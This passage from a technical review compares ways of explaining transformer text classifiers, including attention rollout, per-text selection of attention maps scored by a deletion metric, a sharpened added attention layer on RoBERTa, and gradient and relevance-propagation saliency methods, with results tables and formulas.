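Rollout, which combines layers using only their attention weights, did worse than the last layer alone on three datasets and about equally well on the fourth. Chefer and colleagues' method, which adds gradients and relevance scores, beat both on all four.

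The scores for attention × gradient are so low that they probably reflect an error. When Han and colleagues removed the tokens with the lowest scores first, the areas were .707, .660, .681 and .709. The method apparently ranked the tokens well but in reverse order, as would happen if someone used the gradient of the loss instead of the class score. If the order were corrected, this simple method would beat Contrast-CAT on two datasets and come close on the other two.

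Contrast-CAT also has an advantage in this test. It compares a token's vectors with those from up to 30 texts of other classes and weights the differences by gradients and attention. It then runs a deletion test on each resulting map and averages only the best ones, so it should do well when researchers evaluate it by deletion.

The gains in plausibility are smaller. In Mihaila's comparison, a later method by Chefer and colleagues had a token F1 of .350 on SST-2 and .391 on HateXplain, .02 to .03 more than averaged last-layer attention. A variant from *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024), which passes relevance only through heads judged important, got the same scores.

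### Choosing a map for each prediction

Mylonas and colleagues use raw attention weights but search for the best way to interpret them. Their 784 candidates combine 14 options for the heads (one of the 12, the average or the product), 14 for the layers, and four ways to turn the resulting matrix into a map: the [CLS] row, the [CLS] column, or the mean or maximum of each column.

Their deletion test, called RFT, divides each token's effect on the predicted probability $p$ by the token's rank. For a text of $S$ tokens with positive weights, the score is

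$$\text{RFT} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \frac{p(x) - p(x^{(-i)})}{r_i},$$

where $x^{(-i)}$ is the text with token $i$ replaced by a marker for unknown words and $r_i$ is the token's rank in the map. Suppose that replacing "dull" lowers the probability by .30, "painfully" by .10, "plot" by .05 and the other two words by nothing. A map with the order "the", "was", "dull", "painfully", "plot" scores .027, and the best possible order scores .073.

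The table compares a plain average over heads and layers with one choice for a whole dataset and a new choice for every text:

| Dataset | Plain average | One choice per dataset | One choice per text | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | .455 | .465 | .528 | .487 |
| Movie reviews | .132 | .137 | .242 | .062 |
| Hummingbird | .226 | .269 | .408 | .151 |
| e-SNLI | .246 | .453 | .636 | .277 |

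Choosing a map for each text performs best every time, but RFT is used both to choose the map and to score it. Even useless candidates could score well this way. Five words have 120 possible orders, so 784 random rankings would include the best one with a probability of about 99.9%. Longer texts have far more orders, but the search would still favor maps that score well by chance, an advantage Integrated Gradients lacks because it has only one candidate per text.

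The search also has little purpose if the goal is a high RFT. To score the candidates, Mylonas and colleagues must first measure how much each token changes the prediction, and ranking the tokens by those changes already gives the highest possible RFT without using attention. Choosing per dataset is more informative because researchers can make the choice on some texts and test it on others. This choice also usually matched human highlights better.

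### One sharpened attention layer on top

Instead of combining existing heads, Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, added a new attention layer above RoBERTa. They adapted it from *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (2018), which used a BiLSTM. The layer gives each final token vector $T_i$ a score $u_i$ between 0 and 1, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum $c$:

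$$a_i = \frac{u_i^{\beta}}{\sum_k u_k^{\beta}}, \qquad c = \sum_i a_i T_i .$$

The classifier no longer reads [CLS] directly, so all the evidence must again pass through a single map. The exponent $\beta$ sharpens the map. If one of five tokens has a score of .9 and the others have .3, its weight is .43 with $\beta = 1$ and .69 with $\beta = 2$, the value that Bujel and colleagues chose. Two penalties push the lowest score in each sentence toward 0 and the highest toward the sentence's label, which is 1 or 0.

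They trained the model only on sentence labels and tested whether the map found the words that annotators had marked. Two datasets (FCE and BEA 2019) contain learners' essays with grammatical errors, and CoNLL 2010 contains expressions of uncertainty, such as "may". MAP is the average precision of the word ranking, averaged over sentences:

| Method | FCE, F1 / MAP | BEA 2019, F1 / MAP | CoNLL 2010, F1 / MAP |
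|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | .232 / .340 | .167 / .270 | .016 / .142 |
| BiLSTM with attention layer | .287 / .486 | .185 / .317 | .724 / .878 |
| LIME on RoBERTa | .246 / .379 | .021 / .314 | .571 / .784 |
| Best single RoBERTa head | .243 / .480 | .197 / .406 | .256 / .798 |
| Added layer, not sharpened | .322 / .489 | .229 / .358 | .085 / .200 |
| Added layer, sharpened | .333 / .539 | .244 / .411 | .673 / .912 |

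The sharpened layer had the highest MAP on all three datasets, and RoBERTa classified the sentences as well as before. Without sharpening, the layer nearly failed on CoNLL 2010, and in one example it gave every word a score of .99. Bujel and colleagues attribute this to the transformer below, which has already spread the evidence over many positions. Sharpening makes the layer favor some of those positions, but the vectors there still mix information from different words. They measured only plausibility, so the experiment doesn't show whether the evidence came from the highlighted words.

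Bujel and colleagues chose the best single head using a separate set of sentences with annotated words, so its scores are not inflated by a lucky choice. On BEA 2019, this head ranked the errors almost as well as the added, sharpened layer and much better than the BiLSTM. The added layer's main advantage there is that it needs no annotated words.

### Saliency methods as an alternative

Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should repair attention maps. In most of the debate, the goal is to find the input words that mattered most for a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods, such as gradient methods, relevance propagation, and occlusion (removing words and observing the effect), are designed for this goal. They typically cover the whole path from the words to the output. Most are also easy to compute, since a gradient takes one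 line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

Their argument depends on the goal. They think it is worth studying what attention heads do, and they accept that attention maps may help other users, such as people who need to complete a task faster.

The usual reply is that saliency methods also disagree with each other, as Neely and colleagues found on DistilBERT. You and colleagues tested one or more methods of each kind on BERT-base. They measured the correlation of each map with leave-one-out scores, which show the effect of masking one word at a time. They also removed words step by step and compared the model's output when the least important words went first with its output when the most important went first. A larger gap is better:

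| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | .78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −.05 | .12 | .00 | −.72 |
| Attention rollout | .08 | .35 | .04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | .22 | .83 | .25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | .52 | .79 | .26 | 6.75 |

Integrated Gradients did worse than rollout on every measure, so saliency methods are not always better than attention. Both forms of relevance propagation did much better than rollout, which supports Bastings and Filippova's recommendation, provided developers choose the method carefully. The best method for SST depends on the test, since CP-LRP is far closer to leave-one-out but AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap.

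Leave-one-out is not a perfect standard either. On IMDB, both LRP methods had about twice the gap of leave-one-out. If a long review contains two phrases that would each justify a negative label, masking a word in one of them changes little. Leave-one-out therefore gives both phrases low scores, even though removing both could reverse the prediction. More broadly, Bastings and Filippova argue that a score for each word, whether from attention or saliency, cannot show how words depend on each other.
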